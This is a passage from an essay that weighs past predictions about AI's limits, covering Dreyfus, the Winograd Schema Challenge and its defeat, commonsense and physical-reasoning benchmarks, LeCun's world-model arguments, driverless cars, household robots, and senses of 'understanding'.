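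Machine intuition also fails in ways that human intuition does not. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a program stronger than any person. The opponent played poor Go but lured KataGo into misjudging large ring-shaped groups of stones, a mistake that human players can anticipate. KataGo's learned sense of which groups are safe was not quite the same as a person's.

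### Language

In his table, Dreyfus rules out programs that translate natural language. This is his clearest error, because by 2025 language models had matched professional translators in several language pairs.

Dreyfus was right that the meanings of words in a sentence depend on each other, but he was wrong to think that a machine made of discrete parts could hold only discrete meanings. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. It adjusts these numbers dozens of times, once in each layer of the network, in light of other words in the text. The meaning of "pen" can stay partly undecided while the model processes the rest of the sentence, so the model never has to fix one word's meaning exactly before starting on another. If ambiguity tolerance means using context to settle a meaning as far as a task requires, language models have a good deal of it, though they still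 miss cues that people catch.

### A different sort of computer

Neural networks differ from the programs Dreyfus criticised, but they run on digital computers, so whether they confirm or refute his view depends on what he meant by a different sort of computer.

The 1965 wording mostly counts against Muehlhauser's reading that Dreyfus meant only computers programmed with the techniques of the day. Dreyfus looked forward to "non-digital automata" and contended in a footnote that machines able to handle area II "could not be digital computers". He granted that a brain could in principle be simulated digitally, but dismissed the idea in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long.

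However, Dreyfus quoted Shannon's hope for a computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and whose individual parts would not have simple, easily described functions. That is a fair description of a neural network. Dreyfus also argued that when a digital computer simulates another device, the computer handles information about the device's physics, while the device itself handles the information that matters. By the same reasoning, a chip that runs a language model only multiplies numbers, and the network is the different sort of computer Shannon hoped for.

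This defence supports Dreyfus's diagnosis but not his forecast. He told researchers that they could do "nothing directly" towards intelligent machines with the computers they had. Yet Frank Rosenblatt had been simulating small learning networks, called perceptrons, on digital computers since the 1950s. These were far simpler than a brain, and simulating them did not require knowing the brain's equations. Papert was right that size would matter, but he also overlooked this approach. He classed people who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organizing machines as extremists, alongside Dreyfus.

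Dreyfus later changed his position. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, wrote that AI based on symbols and rules had been tested and had failed. Neural networks, including simulated ones, were worth trying again, they wrote, but might only be getting "a deserved chance to fail". They suspected that a network would need human needs and emotions and a humanlike body before it could generalise as people do. Language models have learned to translate without any of these, which is evidence against the suspicion, at least for translation. In the 1997 broadcast Dreyfus went further and said he saw no reason why a computer simulating neurons wouldn't be intelligent. He still predicted that a robot programmed only with symbolic rules would not understand natural language, and that prediction has held up well.

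The encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes Dreyfus as saying in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up." This is a reasonable claim about the symbolic programme and about Simon's forecast for chess, which took forty years instead of ten, but it does not cover what Dreyfus had written about digital computers.

Armstrong and colleagues, whose study of famous AI predictions came out before AlphaGo's victory, judged that Dreyfus had been right about the following decades, and largely for the right reasons, but overconfident about AI's limits. He did not foresee that researchers would invent ways around the problems he had identified. His later reinterpretations did not change their assessment. Their verdict seems right overall, but their example of chess is weak. They credit him with seeing that decent chess programs were a long way off,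 but Mac Hack beat him about two years after his paper. Language is a better example, because machines took another half-century to translate well.

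## Common sense: the Winograd Schema Challenge

Bar-Hillel built his case on one sentence about a pen. A single sentence makes a poor test because a programmer can supply the answer. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed testing machines on a collection of short sentences that people seem to need common sense to understand. He called the test the Winograd Schema Challenge, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared" is replaced with "advocated".

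### Replacing Turing's conversation

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) offered the test as an alternative to Turing's imitation game. They agreed with Turing that people should judge a machine by its behaviour, but they disliked using conversation for this. A machine playing the game has to pretend to be a person, and it can avoid hard questions with jokes and small talk. Two interrogators may also reach different verdicts from the same transcript.

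They wanted a test that covers a broad range of subjects, that native English-speaking adults can pass easily, and that anyone can mark without expert judges. They also wanted to be able to say that people who pass it are thinking. They considered the captcha, a distorted image of a number that people can read and programs of the time mostly could not, but rejected it as too narrow. They pointed out that a program trained on an enormous database of distorted digits might do as well as people without thinking in any full sense.

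They did not expect something similar to happen to their own test, which they called "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge body of English text would probably not help much. A reader has to know why a council might refuse a permit, and they thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of "feared" and "advocated" would lead a program to the right group in each case.

This amounts to a pegged forecast that machines would not reach human-level accuracy on the test without common sense. But the designers also meant the test to be evidence of common sense. If a machine passed, people could conclude either that it had common sense or that the test had never required any.

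### Six conditions for a schema

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists six conditions that a pair of sentences must meet. Two of its five authors, Davis and Morgenstern, helped design the challenge.

1. The sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun that could refer to either.
3. Read naturally, the pronoun refers to a different noun phrase in each sentence.
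4. The meanings of the individual words do not settle the matter. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails this condition, because pills cannot be pregnant.
5. Simple counts of which words occur together do not settle it either. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast is no good, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.
6. Both sentences sound natural and are easy to understand. Ideally a reader would not even notice the ambiguity.

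The best-known schema is Levesque's "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", which is paired with a version ending in "small". "It" refers to the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" both times, which is wrong for "large". A program that always picks the subject of the sentence will make the opposite mistake. Any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word gives the same answer for both versions, so it must be wrong for one of them. The contest rules called for one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program using only such clues would average 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

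The only remaining clue is the changed word, which should not be enough to reveal the answer because trophies and suitcases can both be large or small. A person finds the answer by knowing that a thing doesn't fit in a container when the thing is too large or the container is too small.

Good schemas were hard to write. Davis wrote most of the published ones in the summer of 2010, at a steady three an hour. He and his colleagues wanted to use "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish", with "worthless" as the alternative to "foolish", but "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book", and they could not fix this. The standard collection stopped at 285 sentences, and researchers usually report results on the first 273.

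### From guessing to 90 per cent

The challenge ran as a contest only once, at an AI conference in 2016. The qualifying round used 60 pronoun problems taken from existing texts. Such problems are easier to collect than schemas because they don't have to come in pairs. Six systems entered, and the best, by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, scored 58 per cent. According to NYU's web page for the contest, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the rules meant that nobody won a prize and the second round did not take place. Liu's system scored 52.8 per cent on the 273 published schemas.

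Most of the other contestants had written knowledge into their systems by hand, as Lenat did on a far larger scale, but they had included only the facts needed for the examples published beforehand. Their systems did no better than chance on new ones. A program that Sharma described in 2019 shows that this approach had more trouble preparing the input than drawing the inference. The program solved 84.2 per cent of the schemas when a person analysed the sentences and supplied the background knowledge, but fewer than half when a parser processed the sentences.

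The designers had expected people to score close to 100 per cent, but online crowd workers in one study got 92.1 per cent on 143 of the published schemas, and paid volunteers in another got 92 per cent on 89 unpublished ones. On a related set in a different format, people scored 96.1 per cent. One team reported a human score of only 86.5 per cent on the published collection, in a footnote that did not describe the method.

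Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, used no hand-written knowledge. They put each candidate in place of the pronoun and used language models to calculate which version was more probable. For the trophy sentence, this can mean comparing

P("is too large" | "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy")

with

P("is too large" | "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase")

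and choosing the candidate that gives the higher number. The models had never practised on pronoun problems. They had only learned to predict words, from a great deal of text in which people explain why things don't fit.

The method solved 63.7 per cent of the schemas, about 14 points above guessing. Trinh and Le thought it showed "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge", which was a generous description of that score. Saba (2018), in *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?*, replied that data-driven approaches could not be serious models of the common sense needed to understand language. Within about a year, such approaches had nearly reached the human score.

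| System | Year | Further training on pronoun problems | Score on the 273 schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and Le's models | 2018 | No | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | No | 70.7% |
| BERT | May 2019 | Yes | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa | November 2019 | Yes | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | No | 88.3% |

BERT and RoBERTa are language models from Google and Facebook respectively. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, produced the BERT result. RoBERTa scored much higher after training on WinoGrande, a collection of tens of thousands of problems modelled on the schemas. GPT-3, a far larger model from OpenAI, came close to RoBERTa's score without being trained on such problems.

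### The designers' verdict

Kocijan and colleagues accepted that machines had beaten the challenge but denied that the machines had acquired common sense. They wrote that large language models did very well at working out pronouns, but that there was "little evidence" the models could do commonsense reasoning consistently well. They thus gave up the premise that beating the challenge requires common sense.

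They blamed themselves for several mistaken assumptions. They had thought schemas would be easy to write in bulk and easy to check against the conditions, but only the first two conditions are easy to check. The fifth, for instance, depends on the choice of texts for counting words, and the designers had relied on the number of Google search results, which now seemed to them far too crude. More importantly, they had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret these pronouns, a machine would have to as well.

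Several colleagues had warned them. On 5 February 2011 Hofstadter emailed Davis about the new challenge, predicting that "new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would solve it without solving the problem of understanding at all. He had already seen a chess program succeed without the general intelligence he once thought it would need. He liked Winograd's sentence but thought it was one type of example among thousands, and he feared that a prize would attract engineers looking for tricks rather than people interested in what understanding is. Two months later Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge, which is roughly what Kocijan did.

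Kocijan and colleagues say that the critics were right. Hofstadter was right that machines would pass the test and leave its designers unconvinced, but only partly right about how they would do it. The contestants who tailored their systems to the published examples failed. RoBERTa, which was given thousands of practice problems, fits his warning better. But GPT-3 was built to predict text in general and could also translate, summarise and answer questions, so it was probably not relying on a trick that works only on pronouns.

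In 2013 another researcher, Charles Ortiz, suggested making systems explain their answers. The designers decided against it because nobody had a clear way to grade explanations. Other teams later collected correct and incorrect explanations for the schemas and tested whether models could tell them apart. As of 2022, models that gave the right answer often could not pick the right reason for it. This is better evidence for the verdict than some of the failures Kocijan and colleagues cite, such as garbled speech transcription and clumsy robots. Those failures came mostly from other kinds of systems, so they do not show how a language model solved a schema.

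### How much the shortcuts explain

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) considered the progress only apparent and attributed it to lax marking, accidental clues in the sentences, and large training sets that supplied the knowledge and reasoning the test was supposed to detect. When they corrected for all three, the scores of existing models dropped significantly.

The marking was lax because researchers usually scored each sentence separately. A program that guesses gets half of the sentences right, but only a quarter of the pairs if both sentences must be right. Scoring by pairs would also lower human scores, from 92 per cent to about 85 per cent if people's mistakes were independent.

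Another team found that word associations accidentally give away the answers to 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6 per cent. In one of these, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees. A program that used such associations to get all 37 right and guessed on the other 236 would average only about 57 per cent, so simple associations explain little of the rise to 90 per cent.

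Models might also have memorised the answers, since the schemas had been on the web for years. The designers had foreseen this and made it an exception to their claim that the test was Google-proof. However, RoBERTa scored 89 per cent in June 2019 on 145 test items drawn from unpublished schemas, so it cannot have memorised those answers. Some items had no twins, though, and the model had trained on similar problems.

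Kocijan and colleagues also note that Elazar's team studied systems with special training, not those, like GPT-3, that learned only by predicting text. Even so, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), a study that used paraphrased test sentences, experiments in 2020 found that models could make mistakes when a schema's tense or gender was changed or a word was replaced with a synonym. A person who knows why a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase would not be confused by a change of tense. The language models of 2019 and 2020 seem to have learned something more general than word associations but less dependable than common sense.

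### WinoGrande

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) tried to repair the test. Systems already came close to human scores on the schemas, but the team did not believe that any of them had common sense. Online workers wrote about 44,000 problems, and other workers checked that people could answer them easily. To remove accidental clues, the team converted each problem into numbers with RoBERTa and trained many simple classifiers on them. They then threw out problems that more than 75 per cent of the classifiers solved, and repeated this until 12,282 were left.

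MIT Technology Review's headline, *AI still doesn’t have the common sense to understand human language*, reflects how people read the first results on the new test. The best model scored 79.1 per cent and humans scored 94. By 2021 a model called UNICORN had reached 91.3 per cent.

WinoGrande was meant to be a harder test, but it had its own faults. In an item about a waiter who cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths, the sentence itself states which of them are square. Another item says that Justin has bipolar disorder and Robert has anxiety, then asks who had terrible nerves. The association between anxiety and nerves is the kind the filter was supposed to remove. The filter also often deleted one twin from a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56 per cent of the remaining problems had no twin, so they lacked the feature that made the original schemas hard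 to solve by shortcuts. The collection was also large enough to train on, and training on it took RoBERTa to 90.1 per cent on the original challenge.

### Was it ever a test of common sense?

Browning and LeCun (2023), in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, agree that language models passed without common sense. They attribute the test's flaw to a view of language that goes back to the 1950s, rather than to poorly made items. On that view, people understand a sentence by consulting a store of knowledge about the world, so anyone who can interpret the pronouns must have that knowledge. Browning and LeCun reject this view and see the schemas as a test of linguistic competence. They conclude that no test made only of language is likely to reveal much about common sense.

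This explains why better filtering did not keep language models from doing well on WinoGrande. It also fits LeCun's view that human-level intelligence needs a model of the world that text alone does not provide. But accepting it means discounting in advance anything a language model achieves in words. When a friend gives a sensible answer, with a reason, to the question of whether a sofa will fit through a door, people normally take that as a sign of common sense. If a machine's answers to thousands of such questions are not evidence of common sense, those who hold this view need to name a test outside language that would provide it.

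Kocijan and colleagues preferred tests that still used language but dropped the multiple-choice format. They suggested questions with free-form answers about a long document, or new tasks that a system carries out from spoken or written instructions. They admitted that both would be harder to mark. People now use language models for both kinds of work every day, although this use isn't scored.

### Trick questions since 2024

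Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another of the five authors, has argued for years that AI lacks common sense. He and Davis supported the claim by giving GPT-3 everyday problems and collecting its mistakes, including one on a story that an AI researcher had used as an example in 1972. SimpleBench is a standing version of this exercise, with questions about space, time, social situations and traps in wording. One published question lists the numbers of ice cubes that somebody drops into a hot frying pan and asks how many whole cubes are there at the end. The answer is none, because the ice has melted, although the numbers make the question look like an arithmetic problem.

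Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a test of 213 questions with six options each, so guessing yields about 17 per cent. The score is an average over five runs. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7 per cent.

For a while the results supported Marcus. GPT-4o scored 17.8 per cent, barely better than guessing, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 41.7. In November 2025 SimpleBench listed Gemini 3 Pro first at 76.4 per cent, ahead of GPT-5 Pro at 61.6. The site's subtitle at the time was "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models". Claude Fable 5 then reached 81.9 per cent. By 8 September 2026, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 86.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5, both above the human average.

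The lead over people is too small to mean much. The nine participants answered 25 questions each, and sampling error alone puts a margin of about five points on either side of their average. They were also not chosen to represent the public. But the gap that the benchmark was built to show closed within about two years of o1-preview's release. The result is more impressive because the questions were selected for being hard for models.

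Critics can still ask whether models get easy questions right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark released in November 2026, measured this with 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8 per cent when a model had to get every variant in a group right on every repeated try. The best of them scored 92.4 per cent, and Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

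These failures lend some support to the 2022 verdict, which was about doing commonsense reasoning "consistently well". They are weaker evidence that AI has no common sense at all, because the five best models solved every group of variants at least some of the time. The benchmark also overstates how often models fail on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Across all 18 models tested, 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from prompts that depend on seeing an image correctly. Miscounting mugs in a photograph is a failure of perception, which can happen even if a model knows what mugs are. Only four of the 136 groups test common sense and basic physics directly, too few to show whether models reliably have the kind of knowledge that the trophy and suitcase example was meant to test.

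## Physical common sense: objects, cars and robots

In January 2022, a year before he and Browning argued that tests made of words reveal little about common sense, LeCun was interviewed for the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. He described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everybody knows that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", is "never gonna learn about this".

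LeCun used the example to argue that text contains only a tiny part of what people know about the world, so nobody could make a machine intelligent by training it on text alone. He considered Cyc hopeless for the same reason. He also held that learning through a rich channel such as vision is a necessary step towards "real artificial intelligence". He could be wrong about the table but right about text in general, and even if he was wrong about how much text teaches, human-level AI might still need vision.

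### The table

Language models have answered the question about the table correctly since about 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. LeCun had assumed that a model can learn a fact only from a text that explains it. But many texts mention somebody bumping a table and spilling the coffee, or a waiter crossing a room with a full tray, and a model can infer from them what happens to an object when the table under it moves.

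As with Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen, a right answer today proves little, because LeCun's explanation is now on the web. Questions about new arrangements of objects are better evidence. *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* reproduces one from 2023, in which Microsoft researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. ChatGPT, running on an older model, proposed balancing the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 laid the book flat, arranged the eggs on it in three rows of three and put the laptop on top. Probably no one had published instructions for this particular stack.

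GPT-4 still made odd mistakes about ordinary things. In xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023), it had to pick which of an aardvark, a branch and an electrical outlet is least like the other two. It picked the aardvark on the grounds that the others are inanimate, and overlooked that aardvarks and branches are both living things.

In 2024 Freethink discussed a question much like LeCun's. A man puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down several times to inspect it, and counts the vegetables left on top. There are none, but models often got stuck on whether a tomato is a vegetable. Freethink argued that this was because they model language and cannot simulate the scene. The question comes from SimpleBench, on which the best models have since matched human performance. Most SimpleBench questions are unpublished, so the models probably did not improve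 by memorising answers.

### What text teaches

The models at the top of SimpleBench learned from images as well as text, so their scores do not refute a claim about learning from text alone. Older models provide better evidence. *PIQA* (2019) tested physical know-how, such as how to use a plastic bottle to separate an egg yolk from the white. People got about 95 per cent of the questions right and the best model 77 per cent. *PIQA* presented this gap as support for the view that learning about the world from language alone is limiting. It added that a later model might match people after heavy training on similar questions, but that this was not the point. A year later GPT-3, which had learned only from text and without such training, scored nearly 83 per cent, although OpenAI warned that some of the questions might have been in its training data. The early version of GPT-4 that stacked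 the eggs also lacked vision.

Text even conveys some of the structure of things a model has never perceived. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2021 finding that text-only models arrange colour words roughly as people perceive the colours. In another experiment, Patel and Pavlick tested whether GPT-3, given a few examples, could connect words such as "left" and "north" to positions in a grid made of text. The survey concludes that the structure that models learn from text matches that of the physical domain.

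It also reports signs that such knowledge can be shallow. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same. Reasoning models do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy.

LeCun's case against text rests partly on arithmetic. In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated the public text on the internet at 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 million bytes a second, the child has received

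16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes,

or more than fifty times as much. Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed. By July 2026 LeCun's own figures had changed. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he put both the public text and the child's visual input at about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. He was now arguing that a shortage of data is not what holds machines back, but if the two amounts are equal, they no longer show that text contains too little.

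Bytes were a poor measure in any case. A child blind from birth gets none of this visual input and still learns that things on a table move when the table does. But that child has touch and hearing, so the example does not show that text is enough. Text evidently teaches much more about the physical world than LeCun expected in 2022. No one knows whether it could teach enough for human-level AI, and developers have little reason to find out when they can easily add images.

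### World models and cats

By 2024 LeCun was making the broader claim that the kind of language model then in use would not acquire intuitive physics. He called the vision extensions of these models "hacks", because developers did not train them on video or otherwise teach them to understand the world. Models trained on images are therefore fair evidence about this later claim, though they can't settle the original one.

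In a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, Yann LeCun called current AI systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and said that almost no AI agents could predict the outcome of their own actions (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

A small experiment suggests that "completely" was too strong. Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, connected GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model, to a wheeled robot with a camera. After each movement, the model received a new picture and chose to advance, reverse or turn. It found and touched a toy penguin in four of five trials. In one run, the penguin was slightly to the left and disappeared from view when the robot drove too far forward. GPT-5.1 inferred that the penguin was now off to the left and turned that way. When told to knock the penguin over, it rammed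 the toy, backed up to look, and rammed it again because it was still standing.

That second task went less well, with two successes, one partial success and two failures in five trials. The model also steered inefficiently, and once lost the penguin and headed for a different one in the background. Ten trials with one model cannot establish how much it understands. But predicting where an object will be after one's own movement is an ability LeCun said these systems lack.

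He wants AI to have a *world model*, which takes the present state of the world s<sub>t</sub> and a possible action a<sub>t</sub> and predicts the next state:

s<sub>t+1</sub> = F(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)

A machine with such a model can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun explains why he does not expect to get such a model by copying the way language models are trained. A network can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the details in a frame are unpredictable anyway.

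His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the network, the encoder, turns a video into an abstract summary. Another part predicts the summary of the complete video from the summary of a version with pieces missing. The summary can leave out unpredictable details, such as the texture of a carpet. Training has to prevent the encoder from producing the same summary for every video, which would make prediction trivially easy.

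Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports the results of V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's colleagues at Meta released in June 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. It planned movements for robot arms in two laboratories and could pick up and place objects, with no training data from either. This is good evidence that a machine can learn useful physics mostly by watching, but it does not show that other methods can't work.

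In November 2025 LeCun confirmed that he was leaving Meta after 12 years (Fortune, 2025). He co-founded AMI Labs, a Paris-based company that develops world models and has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

LeCun often compares AI with a cat. In remarks quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, he said a cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections in all. He compared this with the number of parameters in the largest language models of 2024, and asked why they were still not as smart as a cat. The comparison suggests that machines lack something other than size. It is hard to score as a forecast, because "cat-level intelligence" has no agreed test and language models already do many things that cats cannot.

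His other forecasts vary in how easily anyone could score them:

- In May 2025 he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI. This has no date, and it depends on what counts as a language model. He told Manyika that systems which generate many candidate answers and select the best are "no longer pure LLMs", so their success would not count against him.
- At Brown he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were "on a good path" to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. That rules out human-level AI before April 2031, and judges could score it if they first agreed on a test.
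- In Seoul on 12 October 2026 he said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand the physical world and not from language models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026).

FutureSearch has made more precise forecasts about his company. It gives a 21 per cent chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028, and its median forecast for the release of AMI Labs' first public product is March 2028.

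### Driverless cars

In Seoul LeCun also pointed out that nobody had built a level-five car, while any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. A level-five car could drive itself anywhere a person can, in all conditions. A level-four car needs no human driver, but only within set limits, such as one city.

He had used the example of the teenager in 2022 to explain why there were no self-driving cars. A new driver already knows that a car steered off a cliff will fall, whereas a program that learns only by trial and error has to fall thousands of times to learn this. Other doubters made a similar argument about rare events. Most driving is routine, but an unlimited number of things might happen on a road, and engineers can't prepare a car for each one. People use common sense to cope with situations they have never met, so these doubters thought cars would need it too.

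The industry's promises were far too optimistic. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless car project, said he hoped his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021, and in 2022 it stopped funding the company developing the technology. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla started its first robotaxi service in June 2025, with a few cars in Austin and an employee in the passenger seat.

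Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. He has scored them every January since and intends to continue until 2050. For most of them, he gave only the earliest year he thought the event could happen.

| Brooks's prediction in 2018 | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Cruise began charging for night rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
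| Similar services in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo served six metropolitan areas at the start of February 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 |

Brooks was much closer than the companies. However, a forecast of this form can fail only if the event comes early. The last item in the table probably did come early. Brooks could dispute this, because he meant the service that Uber and ordinary taxis provide, and Waymo sometimes asks passengers to walk to a convenient stopping place. In January 2023, shortly before Waymo's largest expansion, he wrote that he expected progress to be slower overall than he had thought in 2018.

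Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, provided about 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, and the company counted about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over that distance than it would expect from human drivers in the same places. These cars operate at level four. LeCun's statement that level five does not exist was still correct in October 2026, but it is much narrower than his 2022 remark that "we don't have self driving cars". Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in the suburbs of Phoenix when he made that remark.

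The doubters were right about the delay, and right that rare situations were a large part of the problem. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Any human driver who had seen her fall in front of the car would have known that she might be underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service in 2024.

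Waymo's cars have had trouble with unusual events too. When a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars stopped and blocked the streets. The company said the cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm this, and the outage produced more requests than the staff could handle quickly.

But the doubters were wrong that a useful service had to wait for humanlike common sense. Waymo relied instead on detailed maps, several kinds of sensors, a great deal of real and simulated driving, and remote staff who respond to the cars' requests for guidance. LeCun foresaw something like this in 2022, when he said that companies under time pressure would have to rely on systematic engineering and that there was nothing wrong with doing so. Driverless cars also predict how other road users will respond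 to their movements, so they have a world model in his sense, although it covers only driving.

More general knowledge may still help in the rarest cases. In December 2025 Waymo described a component, trained with Google's Gemini, that uses Gemini's knowledge of the world to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road. If it works well, cars will get some of the common sense they lack from the kind of model that LeCun considers a dead end.

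### Household robots

Household robots are further behind. In 2024 LeCun pointed out that a ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher in one go, and that no robot could. Brooks predicted in his list that a robot able to get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter, would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026 and sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030.

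There has been progress towards both. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. The robots had wheels, so they could not have managed the steps. Their software was built on a model trained on images and text from the web, which is further evidence that such training can help a machine act in the physical world. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid household robot at $20,000. For chores the robot can't do by itself, the buyer can let a company employee control it remotely.

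As with cars, the doubters have been right about the delay, but missing common sense is probably only part of the cause. A robot whose software identifies a wet glass as slippery may still drop it. In a September 2025 essay, Brooks argued that humanoid robots will not learn dexterity from videos of people at work, because the videos do not record what the hands feel. His argument supports LeCun's view that some knowledge has to come from the senses, but the sense here is touch, which neither text nor internet video supplies. In January 2026, Brooks predicted that the dexterity of deployed robots would remain far below that of human hands beyond 2036.

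## Understanding: a word with several meanings

Unlike predictions about driverless cars and household robots, the complaint that language models do not understand what they write is not about an event that people can watch for. Researchers are almost evenly split on whether it is true. In a 2022 survey of 480 people who work on language technology, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing power.

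Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute discuss the survey in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023). One side cites the models' fluent conversation and high exam scores as evidence of understanding. The other replies that the models have learned how words go together without experience of what they describe. Mitchell and Krakauer warn that scores cannot settle whether models understand, because a model may rely on shortcuts. BERT scored 77 per cent on a test of judging arguments, three points below untrained people. Other researchers then found that it relied on cues such as the word "not" and did no better than guessing without them.

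Mitchell and Krakauer think that people understand through concepts, which let them explain causes and generalise from a few cases. But they allow that a machine that uses more correlations than any person could hold in mind might have a different kind of understanding, suited to different problems. This distinction helps a forecaster only if somebody specifies what each kind of understanding would enable a machine to do.

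### Four senses

People who say that a machine understands a subject may mean any of four things:

- *Robust competence*: the machine answers correctly across varied cases, including new ones.
- *An internal model*: something inside the machine has the structure of the subject, as a map has the structure of a town, and the machine uses it to work out answers.
- *Reference*: the machine's words stand for things in the world, so that "bear" means bears.
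- *Conscious grasp*: the machine has the experience of seeing the point.

When "understanding" means robust competence, saying that someone understands something directly predicts how they will behave. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) argues that this is why people find the word useful. Asking someone to explain a principle, or to say what would happen if the facts were different, is quicker than compiling a track record, and it shows whether their competence will transfer to new tasks. This works because people who explain something well can usually also do it, which may or may not be true of machines.

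An internal model matters when circumstances change. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping coloured shapes. It chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. This rule gave the right answer for every example in that puzzle, but it would fail on a pile whose bottom shape filled most of its box. A system with a model of the pile would find the bottom shape in either case.

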